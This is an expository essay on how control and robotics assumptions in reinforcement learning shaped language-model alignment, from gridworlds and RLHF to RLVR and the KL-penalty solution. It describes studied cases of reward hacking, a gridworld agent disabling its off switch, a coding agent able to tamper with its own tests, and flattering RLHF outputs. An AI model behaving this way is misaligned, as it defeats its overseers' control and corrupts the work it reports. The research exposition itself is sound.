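# Assumptions from control and robotics reinforcement learning in the alignment of language models

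## What does reinforcement learning in control and robotics take for granted?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward, a numerical score. It developed from control engineering and the psychology of animal learning, and for most of its history practitioners applied it to robots, industrial plants and games. Developers now use the same mathematics to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Unlike a robot, a language model has no motors, and it has learned from a large part of the internet before reinforcement learning begins.

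Much early work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers intend, described its problems in the vocabulary of robots and games. That vocabulary carried assumptions, most of which are easier to see in a single machine than in the general theory.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rules for moving between states, a reward function and a discount factor. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's main textbook, describe it as a loop. At each time step *t* the learner, or agent, receives the current state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ. One step later the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a single number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, together with a new state Sₜ₊₁. One function captures all of the environment's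 behaviour:

p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability that state s′ and reward r follow, given state s and action a

The probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) calls this memorylessness. Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that still affects the future.

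In a variant of an example from Sutton and Barto's chapter, a robot arm has to pick up a cup. The state is the arm's joint angles and velocities, plus the position of the cup. An action is a voltage for each motor. The reward is +1 on the step when the gripper lifts the cup, minus a small penalty on every step for jerky movement. An episode is one attempt of at most 100 steps, each a tenth of a second long, after which somebody puts the cup back and the arm returns to rest. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state; in modern systems it is a neural network.

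Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. The return from step *t* is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. "Expected" means averaged over chance, since the cup does not always stand in the same place and motors slip.

The designer's small numerical choices decide what a robot arm learns to do. Suppose the arm earns a reward of 1 for lifting a cup, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A smooth reach lifts the cup at step 40 and loses 0.002 per step for jerkiness, for a return of about 0.61. A violent reach lifts it at step 20 but loses 0.02 per step, for a return of about 0.46, so training favours the smooth reach. Without the penalty, the returns are roughly 0.68 for the smooth reach and 0.83 for the violent one, so training favours the violent reach. Without discounting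 either, both reaches return 1, and nothing favours speed. Sutton and Barto set a version of this last case as an exercise, in which a robot never gets better at leaving its maze.

### Costs, values and rewards

Control engineers wrote scores like this, which they called costs, long before anyone in their field spoke of reward. Nathan Lambert, a roboticist by training who now works on language models, writes in his newsletter Interconnects that a cost function began as a closed-form expression an engineer chose to produce a certain behaviour. Distance from a target and energy consumed are the usual examples. A cost multiplied by minus one is a reward, but in practice the two tend to be written differently. A distance changes smoothly and shows at every moment whether the arm is getting closer, whereas a reward of +1 for lifting the cup gives no signal until the first success, which is why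 the field has long been preoccupied with exploration.

The method for minimising such costs over many steps came from Richard Bellman in the 1950s. His dynamic programming rests on the fact that a return contains the next return inside it: Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. The value of a state, v(s), is the expected return from that state onwards, so it obeys the same relation:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)]

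where the second sum runs over every possible next state and reward. Leave the jerk penalty aside and assume that every movement succeeds. A position one step from lifting the cup is then worth 1, a position two steps away 0.99, a position three steps away about 0.98, and the calculation works backwards from the cup until it has priced every position the arm can take.

Bellman's calculation needs all of p in advance. Chris Watkins recalls in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* that this did not look to him like learning. He asked instead what would happen to a small animal that lived inside a Markov decision process, did not know its structure and met one state at a time. His answer was Q-learning, published in 1989, which estimates the values from experience. The attraction for robotics was practical. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, recommend the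 approach for behaviours that are hard to engineer by hand.

The animal in Watkins's question reflects the origins of the field's vocabulary. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word "reward" to the study of conditioning and to Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect, according to which animals tend to repeat responses that are followed by satisfaction. Engineers adopted "reinforcement" in the 1960s. This joined the idea of a cost, which records what an engineer wants from a machine, with the rather different idea of a reward, which is something that an animal such as a hungry rat wants. The mathematics is the same in either case, but anyone who reads "reward" in the second sense is already assuming something about what goes on inside the trained system.

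### The reward lies outside the agent

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. By that rule, a robot's motors, linkages and sensors are outside the agent, and so is the reward. A chip on the robot's arm may well compute the reward, but they write that because this computation defines the task, it "must be beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily".

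The "must" is a stipulation, so it doesn't settle whether a particular machine can reach the circuit or file that produces its reward. Sutton and Barto also say explicitly that the line marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its environment computes the reward and still face a hard problem, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube without being able to solve it. This possibility has no practical relevance for a robot arm whose inputs are joint angles.

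### Five assumptions

*The designer supplies the reward, and it is correct.* Researchers in the field knew that getting the reward right takes work. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces but lose the game, and they advise rewarding only the win. Their theory starts once the designer has got the reward right. After that, as Lambert and colleagues put the assumption, a higher measured reward means better behaviour. This is sensible for a robot arm lifting a cup, because it is easy to see whether the cup has left the table, and an engineer who watches ten attempts will notice if the arm collects reward without lifting anything. Lambert and colleagues observe that most reward and cost functions in control specify an explicit best behaviour, which models of human preference cannot do.

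*The trained policy is a reward maximiser.* The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, says the agent's "sole objective" is to maximise total reward over the long run. This is a fair description of what training selects for, but less obviously of the policy it produces. A policy takes in a state and outputs action probabilities, while the reward goes to the training algorithm, which adjusts the policy. In some older systems this distinction hardly matters. The noughts-and-crosses player in the same chapter keeps a table of its estimated chance of winning from each position and usually moves to the position with the highest estimate, so it does choose by predicted reward. A neural network that has learned to lift cups may not predict reward at all. But when engineers train and test an arm at the same table, "it maximises reward" and "it lifts cups" predict the same movements, so robotics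 researchers had little reason to choose between the two descriptions.

*The learner starts without knowledge.* Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the usual starting point with a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature and finds a sensible rule only after many episodes. The textbook notes that reinforcement learning does not have to start from a blank slate, and that prior information can be critical to efficient learning. Control researchers still tended to start with random policies, because no library of correct motor voltages existed for a new arm. A system that has only ever received joint angles and cup positions cannot hold beliefs about its engineers or the program that scores it, a consequence that attracted little comment.

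*Episodes are separate.* Sutton and Barto write that in an episodic task, each episode begins independently of how the last one ended. The pole goes back to vertical, and the cup goes back to its mark. Sutton and Barto also cover continuing tasks, such as process control or a robot with a long life, but note that the episodic case is mathematically easier. For the arm, the separation is nearly a physical fact, because what it does in one attempt can earn it reward in a later one only through the changes training makes to the policy's weights.

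*The environment is stationary and closed.* The function p does not change over time or depend on the policy. Lambert and colleagues point out that the theory's guarantees come from p being fixed in this way, within closed environments. An environment is closed if the model contains everything the actions affect and everything that affects the outcome. When a robot arm improves, gravity and friction stay the same, and people outside the safety cage don't change their behavior. The arm's motors wear, but slowly, and a learner that keeps making small adjustments can follow slow change. The textbook makes this point about an opponent whose style of play changes gradually.

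### Pretraining, RLHF and RLVR

A language model is trained with reward only after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Pretraining involves no reward and produces a model that continues documents. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with governors, senators and stray calendar entries. Pretraining has also taken most of the computing. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, Lambert puts reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. Reinforcement learning's share of computing has risen since then.

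Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces the hand-written reward function with a learned one. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the pattern. Its developers first trained the pretrained model on examples of instructions with good answers. Then people compared pairs of the model's outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally the language model answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this last stage. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises

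E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the pull. The arm had no use for such a term, since its random starting policy contained nothing worth preserving.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the reward model wherever a program can check the work, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the key or running tests on code. Lambert and his co-workers coined the name in autumn 2024 for Tülu 3, an open model whose RLVR stage used only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 then applied the method on a far larger scale, training on reasoning problems until its scores levelled off. RLVR looks like a return to the robot-arm setting, with a definite task and a mechanical test of success, but the learner is still a pretrained model.

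In the simplest reading of both methods, the whole answer is one action followed by one reward, but each token can also be treated as an action.

### A test for an assumption

Lambert and colleagues warn that "vestigial assumptions" from earlier technologies can return as blind spots in RLHF. Inherited assumptions can also be useful. Whether one is misleading or productive depends on its effect on research, not on whether it is literally true of language models. An assumption was misleading if it hid a problem that arose or drew effort to one that did not, and productive if it predicted a problem or supplied a method that works. The evidence is what happened with language models up to December 2026.

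An assumption can meet one standard and fail another, so a false assumption can still be useful. For example, a researcher who assumes that every trained system is a reward maximiser may be wrong about a system, but the assumption may lead them to look for cheating and find it.

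## How did these assumptions reach language models, fall from favour and return?

### A cleaning robot and nine small grids

In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of safety problems that a machine learning engineer could start work on straight away. They thought that talk of superintelligence had made the subject needlessly speculative, and wrote instead about accidents, in which a system does harm because somebody chose the wrong objective or took too little care over training.

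The paper illustrates its five problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office. The robot may knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (negative side effects). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking, also known as specification gaming). It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it cannot stop to ask about every object (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). What it learns in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

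Amodei and colleagues wrote about both supervised and reinforcement learning, but the first reason they gave for urgency was the growing promise of reinforcement learning, in which an agent and its surroundings keep acting on each other. They judged that systems which only output a recommendation to a person, such as speech systems, had relatively limited potential to do harm, and a text predictor of 2016 would have belonged to that group.

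*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned problems of this sort into programs. The DeepMind team built nine environments to illustrate eight problems. In each, an agent moves up, down, left or right for up to 100 steps on a grid of at most ten cells by ten. The agent receives a reward, and a second score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designer wanted. The team called this score the performance function.

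One grid contains an off switch, a corridor cell on the way to the goal that half the time freezes the agent until the episode ends. A button off to the side disables it. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to press the button takes 16. The direct route earns 40 when the agent gets through and about −100 when it doesn't, an average of about −30. The detour always earns 34, so an agent that maximises reward will disable its off switch. The hidden score excludes interrupted episodes, so it favours the direct route, 40 to 34.

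The team trained two standard algorithms for a million steps on each grid. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the visible reward. The team had expected this, since neither algorithm had any way to guess a score it was never given.

Safety researchers accepted only part of the textbook model. Leike and colleagues say they had to break some of its usual assumptions, including that the reward is correct and that agent and environment interact only through actions and observations. They kept the separate episodes and the learner with no prior knowledge. The lack of knowledge matters in a grid where the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, because it can put a bucket over its head and stop seeing dry ones. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is supposed to know that this is not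 an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler. It could not learn that from a grid of numbers, but a system that had read about gardening would probably know.

The format also determined which topics were on the agenda. Leike and colleagues considered interpretability, scalable oversight and reward learning (the topic that grew into RLHF) important, but left them out because they were harder to express as grids.

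### Learning a reward from comparisons

Five months before the gridworlds, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had already dropped the assumption that the designer supplies the reward, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their examples of tasks without an obvious reward function were cleaning a table and scrambling an egg.

Their method runs three processes at once. In the first, a policy acts in the environment, and a standard algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward predicted by a reward model. In the second, the system picks pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the policy's behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. The third adjusts the reward model so that preferred clips receive a higher total predicted reward. The difference between two clips' totals gives the chance that a person prefers one to the other,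 much as a difference in Elo ratings gives the chance that one chess player beats another.

The team tried this on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding each one's true reward function from the learner. People, mostly contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task, supplied 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. This took them between half an hour and five hours per task, and their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On the robotics tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that consulted the true reward, it did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way. On some games it matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but with human comparisons it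 never got past the first level of Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing.

The most persuasive result came from a task with no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons, in under an hour, to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The authors could not see how anyone would write a reward function for that by hand. They put the cost of an Atari run at about $25 for computing and about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage.

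Christiano and colleagues noticed some of the assumptions built into their benchmarks. In the standard versions of the robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. This signals to the learner that falling is bad, so the researchers removed early endings and left human feedback as the only guide. They also found that comparisons collected only at the start of training were not enough, because the policy moved on to situations the reward model had not seen. In Pong, relying on these early comparisons sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

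They took their training algorithms from existing work. For the robots, they used TRPO from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), whose experiments included simulated walking robots with joint torques as actions.

### From joysticks to text

Two papers extended the method in November 2018. In one, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. The combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, though they also reported specification gaming against the learned reward. InstructGPT later combined demonstrations and comparisons too.

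In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made reward learning into a general programme. To create agents that behave as the user intends, they proposed learning a reward model of the user's intentions and using reinforcement learning to train the agent on it. Where a task is too complex for the user to judge, other agents trained in the same way would help with the judging. The programme rests on two stated assumptions, neither closely tied to robotics. The first is that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

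In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied reward learning to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Three of them, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2017 paper. They moved from simulated environments to language because people express complicated values in language, so reward learning would have to work there to be of practical use. They trained GPT-2, then OpenAI's latest language model, to continue passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise. For style, 5,000 comparisons were enough to make people prefer the result to the original model's output 86% of the time. For summaries, 60,000 comparisons produced models that lifted whole sentences from the source, which the researchers called "smart copiers". Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers may have checked accuracy quickly by looking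 for copied sentences.

The tools came from control and robotics. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robotic locomotion and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The KL penalty is older. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues used KL control to improve a melody-writing network with rules of music theory without erasing what it had learned from data. KL control is a branch of stochastic optimal control in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for departing from an earlier policy. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) applied the idea to conversation, where nobody knows the true reward function and a system that exploits a stand-in can perform worse.

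In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues set the strength of the penalty, β, with a proportional controller, one of the simplest devices in control engineering. The controller raises β when the policy has drifted further from the original model than a chosen target, and lowers it when the policy has drifted less. Each change is proportional to the distance from the target, up to a limit of 2% per update.

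In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues partly attributed the copying problem to a mismatch between what labellers rewarded and what researchers wanted. They trained their labellers closely, answered questions in a shared chat room and collected 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples.

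Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then extended RLHF from summaries to almost anything customers typed. People preferred the answers of their InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The paper traces RLHF back to "simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", and its coauthors also link it to control and robotics research. They include Christiano, Jan Leike and John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper. Two others, Alex Ray and Peter Welinder, had worked on *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), for which OpenAI trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a physical five-fingered robot hand.

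| Work | Tasks | Human comparisons | Starting policy | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots; Atari games | 700 per robotics task; 5,500 per game | Random | TRPO; A2C |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Style; summaries | 5,000; 60,000 | GPT-2 | PPO with KL penalty |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 64,832 | Pretrained model that had imitated human summaries | PPO with KL penalty |
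| Ouyang and colleagues | Customers' instructions | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers for each of about 33,000 prompts | GPT-3 after training on demonstrations | PPO with KL penalty |

### Inheritance or expectation?

Lambert and colleagues see this history as the transfer of optimisation methods from control and robotics, which they suited, to language, which they suit less well. The methods stayed much the same, even though values in language are vague or hard to compute. They think the primary risk in learning human preferences for language models comes from this change of domain.

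The paper sorts the inherited premises into four assumptions and six presumptions. An assumption is an explicit premise that some theoretical literature accepts, such as that all preferences can be quantified or that reward maximisation problems have optimal solutions. A presumption is an implicit premise of common practice, such as that pairwise comparisons can serve as a basis for human values or that one reward model can represent many people once their comparisons are pooled. The distinction is helpful because the two kinds of premise spread differently. Economists have argued in print over whether preferences can be measured at all, while a habit of practice spreads when one team copies another's procedure, without anyone having to defend it.

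A simpler explanation of why alignment research looked the way it did is that researchers expected developers to build advanced AI by reinforcement learning from scratch, and studied the systems they expected. Between 2016 and 2018 this was a reasonable guess, because reinforcement learning had mastered Atari games and Go, while language models could do little. Amodei and colleagues gave the promise of reinforcement learning as a reason for concern, and "AI Safety Gridworlds" says that its problems were chosen with very powerful agents in mind. In their paper on reward modelling, Leike and colleagues thought reinforcement learning general enough to describe "essentially all economically valuable tasks that can be done on a computer". On this account, the robots and grids were stand-ins for a future agent, and the field's roots in control engineering explain rather little.

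The simpler explanation seems right for the choice of problems, since nobody wrote about a robot disabling its own vision out of attachment to robots. But it doesn't explain which premises researchers kept when they moved to text. Lambert and colleagues have a better case on that question, though it is weaker than they suggest.

The researchers who brought these methods to language models changed them considerably. They replaced the random starting policy with a pretrained model and added a penalty to preserve what it had learned. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, and Ouyang and colleagues ended the episode after a single response. Researchers also openly acknowledged some of the issues they supposedly overlooked. Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside the questions of whose preferences to use and how to combine them. Ouyang and colleagues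 wrote that their procedure aligns a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

However, developers did very little to test one inherited feature. The algorithm still required a reward function, and they used a reward model, which is a neural network. No one can check a neural network by reading it, as an engineer can check a cost function for a robot arm. Lambert and colleagues point out that, as of 2023, developers had seldom released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously.

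### "Simulators" and language agents

By 2022 the most general AI systems had come from text prediction, and some researchers concluded that the field had spent years preparing for the wrong kind of system. The best-known statement of this view is *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous researcher Janus that the AI safety company Conjecture published in September 2022. Janus observed that people had thought hard about where reinforcement learning leads in the limit, but surprisingly little about the limit of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict parts of its training data.

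Janus proposed thinking of a pretrained model as a simulator. The laws of physics can produce a person with goals or a rock, but the laws themselves have no goals. Similarly, GPT can continue a text as a character who wants something or as a weather report. It makes sense to ask about the character's goals, but asking about GPT's goals may be a mistake.

Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the pioneers of alignment spent the 2010s debating which of several AI designs would be safest, and that the first really interesting AIs then matched none of them. He advised readers to forget ChatGPT and think of language models as they were in early 2022, before a layer of training covered up how alien they are. His claim was accurate for those earlier models, which continued whatever text they received and did not obviously seek reward.

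The older framing remained in use. In the same month as Janus's essay, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) used the example of a household robot that could clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If cleaning these rooms is really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a robot whose simplified reward makes it clean the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen achieves 2.5 rather than 3. The mathematics holds for any system that optimises a proxy, but a reader who had just learned that language models do not do this could reasonably wonder when it would apply.

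The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini went further than Janus and argued that the new systems were much safer. Their essay, which they entered in a competition run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when GPT-4 was state of the art, is about language agents, programs that keep their beliefs, goals and plans in files of ordinary English and repeatedly call a language model to decide what to do next. In one experiment, such agents populated a simulated town. A character called Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day canvassing his neighbours, without needing a reward function.

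This, they argue, avoids the problem of rewarding the wrong thing. Engineers once rewarded a robot for the height of a red brick's underside, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but the robot turned the brick upside down. A language agent can read an instruction to put the red brick on the blue one, and its common sense will rule out flipping the brick instead. It should also distinguish means from ends. If it learns that keys open chests, it will not keep collecting keys once there are no chests left to open.

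Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attach numbers to the argument, starting from estimates by Joseph Carlsmith that imply a probability of about 10% that artificial general intelligence, once it exists, leads to an existential catastrophe through loss of human control. If language agents cut two of the component probabilities tenfold and halve another, the result falls to about 0.05%. With smaller reductions, it falls to 1.9%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present these figures as illustrations, but they show how much the two thought the change of architecture might reduce the risk.

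It was too much weight, because a goal in English is only as safe as the model that interprets it, and developers had already begun to shape those models with reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention evidence that models trained by RLHF tend to tell users what those users expect to hear, but they count it against RLHF and not against language agents, which run on the same models. To the worry that the model inside an agent might develop goals of its own, they reply that the model doesn't know its answers are steering an agent, and that its weights stay fixed while the agent runs. Both points were true only because of how people built language agents at the time.

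They acknowledged that their argument might fail if language agents struggled with tasks that call for know-how or experimentation and reinforcement learning did better at them, because developers would then have an incentive to invest in it again.

### The return of large-scale reinforcement learning

At OpenAI the change had started by 2023. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, the company had a breakthrough that year, known as Strawberry, and soon afterwards set up a team called Agents, led by the researcher Daniel Selsam, to build on it. OpenAI wanted systems that could complete complex tasks, and did not at first distinguish between agents and reasoning models. The team's work contributed to o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering and released in September 2024. Tülu 3 introduced the name RLVR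 that autumn, and DeepSeek R1 followed in January 2025.

Several of the people behind o1 had trained robots. Jerry Tworek, whom OpenAI lists as the overall leader of the research, had five years earlier developed the simulated cube for the project described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Litwin and colleagues, 2019). Ilge Akkaya, that paper's first author, is among o1's foundational contributors. Three more of o1's leaders, Wojciech Zaremba, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, co-wrote the 2018 robot-hand paper. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, writes in *Jakub and Szymon* that the company "would not be OpenAI without" Pachocki and Sidor.

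This overlap shows that OpenAI had people who knew how to run reinforcement learning on a large scale, but not that they brought a roboticist's assumptions with them. OpenAI was a small company in 2018, people changed projects, and the o1 list also contains many names with no connection to robotics.

Changes in the tasks also brought the assumptions back. RLVR tests success mechanically, so it was already closer to a robot arm's practice with a cup than InstructGPT's training was. Developers then extended the training from mathematics to software and computer use, where a model takes many actions in sequence and sees the effects of each. The agent that Leike and colleagues described in 2018, which would work interactively with a mouse and keyboard, resembles these systems more than it resembles the chatbots that came in between. Some of the grids also seem more relevant now, because a coding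 agent that can edit files on the machine that runs its tests may be able to interfere with its own reward.

The return of these assumptions seriously weakened Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument. They had imagined a planner with common sense that took its goals from an English sentence and was not shaped by any reward for results. RLVR adds such a reward by training the planner itself on whether its plans pass a check. The planner still gets its goal in English, but if the check is faulty, training favours plans that exploit the fault, regardless of the stated goal.

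Janus's account has held up better. It remains a reasonable description of pretraining, and Conjecture had allowed in its summary that self-supervised learning might create artificial general intelligence "or its foundation", the second of which has proved more accurate. The expectation of 2016 has also come true only in part, because leading developers do not train their language models by reinforcement learning from scratch. They first train them on a large part of the internet, which probably includes what Amodei and colleagues wrote about the cleaning robot.

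## What kind of reinforcement learning problem is training a language model?

Text generation satisfies the definition of a Markov decision process exactly. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with the new token added to the end. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write this rule as a transition with probability 1 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. A reward model or an automatic check then scores the whole text, and the earlier steps receive no reward.

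| | Robot arm lifting a cup | Language model answering a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| State | Joint angles and velocities, position of the cup | Prompt and text so far |
| Action | A voltage for each motor | The next token |
| Next state | Depends on physics and partly on chance | The text plus the token, with certainty |
| Reward | +1 for lifting the cup, small penalties on the way | One score at the end |
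| Discount factor | Below 1, for example 0.99 | 1 |
| Starting policy | Random | Pretrained model |

Much of the difficulty in the arm's problem comes from p, the function that gives the probability of what happens next, because the arm has to learn by trial what a voltage does to a joint. When a language model adds a token to a text, the result is already known. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the only randomness comes from the policy's choice of tokens. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the transitions as "deterministic and known" and treats the reward as the missing component, which developers have to build from data. In control, the engineer usually writes the reward and the learner has to discover the transitions.

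Because the transitions are known, a developer can return to any state by supplying the same text again, and can collect 16 different answers to one prompt as easily as one. With a physical arm, somebody would have to return every joint and the cup to the same position before each of the 16 attempts.

Bellman's method of computing a value for every state is impossible in practice for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 500 tokens. A robot arm can also reach the same position by many routes, so what it learns on one route helps on the others. In text generation, the state is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state.

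The process is memoryless, as the theory requires, because the state contains the whole past. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) nevertheless uses a partially observable version of the model, in which the text is only what the policy observes of the true state. This describes a conversation more accurately, because what a user needs is often not in the text. The distinction makes no difference to a training algorithm whose grader is also given only the text.

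### One answer, one reward

The token-by-token description contains more structure than the training signal uses. If every reward before the end is zero and the discount factor is 1, the return from every token of an answer y to a prompt x is the same number, r(x, y). The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the expected return is

Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

Without the intermediate states, the model chooses one answer and receives one reward. The next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of the answer, so the choice doesn't affect later situations. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" in a casino, and Lambert and Calandra classify RLHF as one for these reasons. The classification applies to single answers, but an agent that runs a command and reads the result faces a multi-step problem again, because its action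 affects what it sees next.

The discount factor is deliberately set to 1. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a 500-token answer would be worth less than 0.01 at the first token, though the opening of an answer may matter as much as its close. Lambert writes that there is no principled reason to give early tokens less weight when the score is for the whole answer. But as in Sutton and Barto's maze exercise, a reward without a discount does not favour a short answer over a long one. Many developers of reasoning models have added explicit penalties for length.

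Training treats the tokens of an answer as a block in another respect. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the network's weights in the direction that raises expected reward, use the formula

∇E[r] = E[ r(x, y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more likely, and the same reward multiplies all of them. If a correct solution to an equation includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. The difference between the detour and the useful steps shows up only over many samples, in which some correct answers have the detour and others don't.

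Two papers from 2025 draw opposite conclusions from this. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* argues that the single reward is sufficient, so developers do not have to design a reward for every token, which is often costly or infeasible. *RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual assumptions reduce the sequential problem to a bandit. The paper concludes that GRPO, the algorithm behind many reasoning models, is equivalent to a form of filtered supervised fine-tuning, in which a model generates answers and learns to imitate the good ones.

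Both seem right about the mathematics, and they disagree mainly about whether to call the result reinforcement learning. Two qualifications matter more than the name. A player can try every arm of a casino bandit, but a language model has far too many possible answers to try them all. The model can also learn only from answers it already sometimes produces. For this reason, many developers of reasoning models select problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, so that there are both right and wrong answers to compare.

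Code can also easily break the equivalence between the two descriptions. Lambert compares answers of four and seven tokens. If the program averages over the tokens within each answer, each token has a weight of 1/4 in the short answer and 1/7 in the long one. A long wrong answer is then penalized less per token than a short wrong one, so training can encourage models to write longer answers when they are wrong, a preference that is not part of either the Markov decision process or the bandit.

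### What the KL penalty does

Written out for a single prompt, the RLHF objective with its KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

This has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Taking −β outside both sums gives

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) { log π(y) − log [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] }

The quantity in square brackets is positive for every answer the reference model can produce, but it does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

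π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this back leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, which is obtained by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescaling the results to sum to one.

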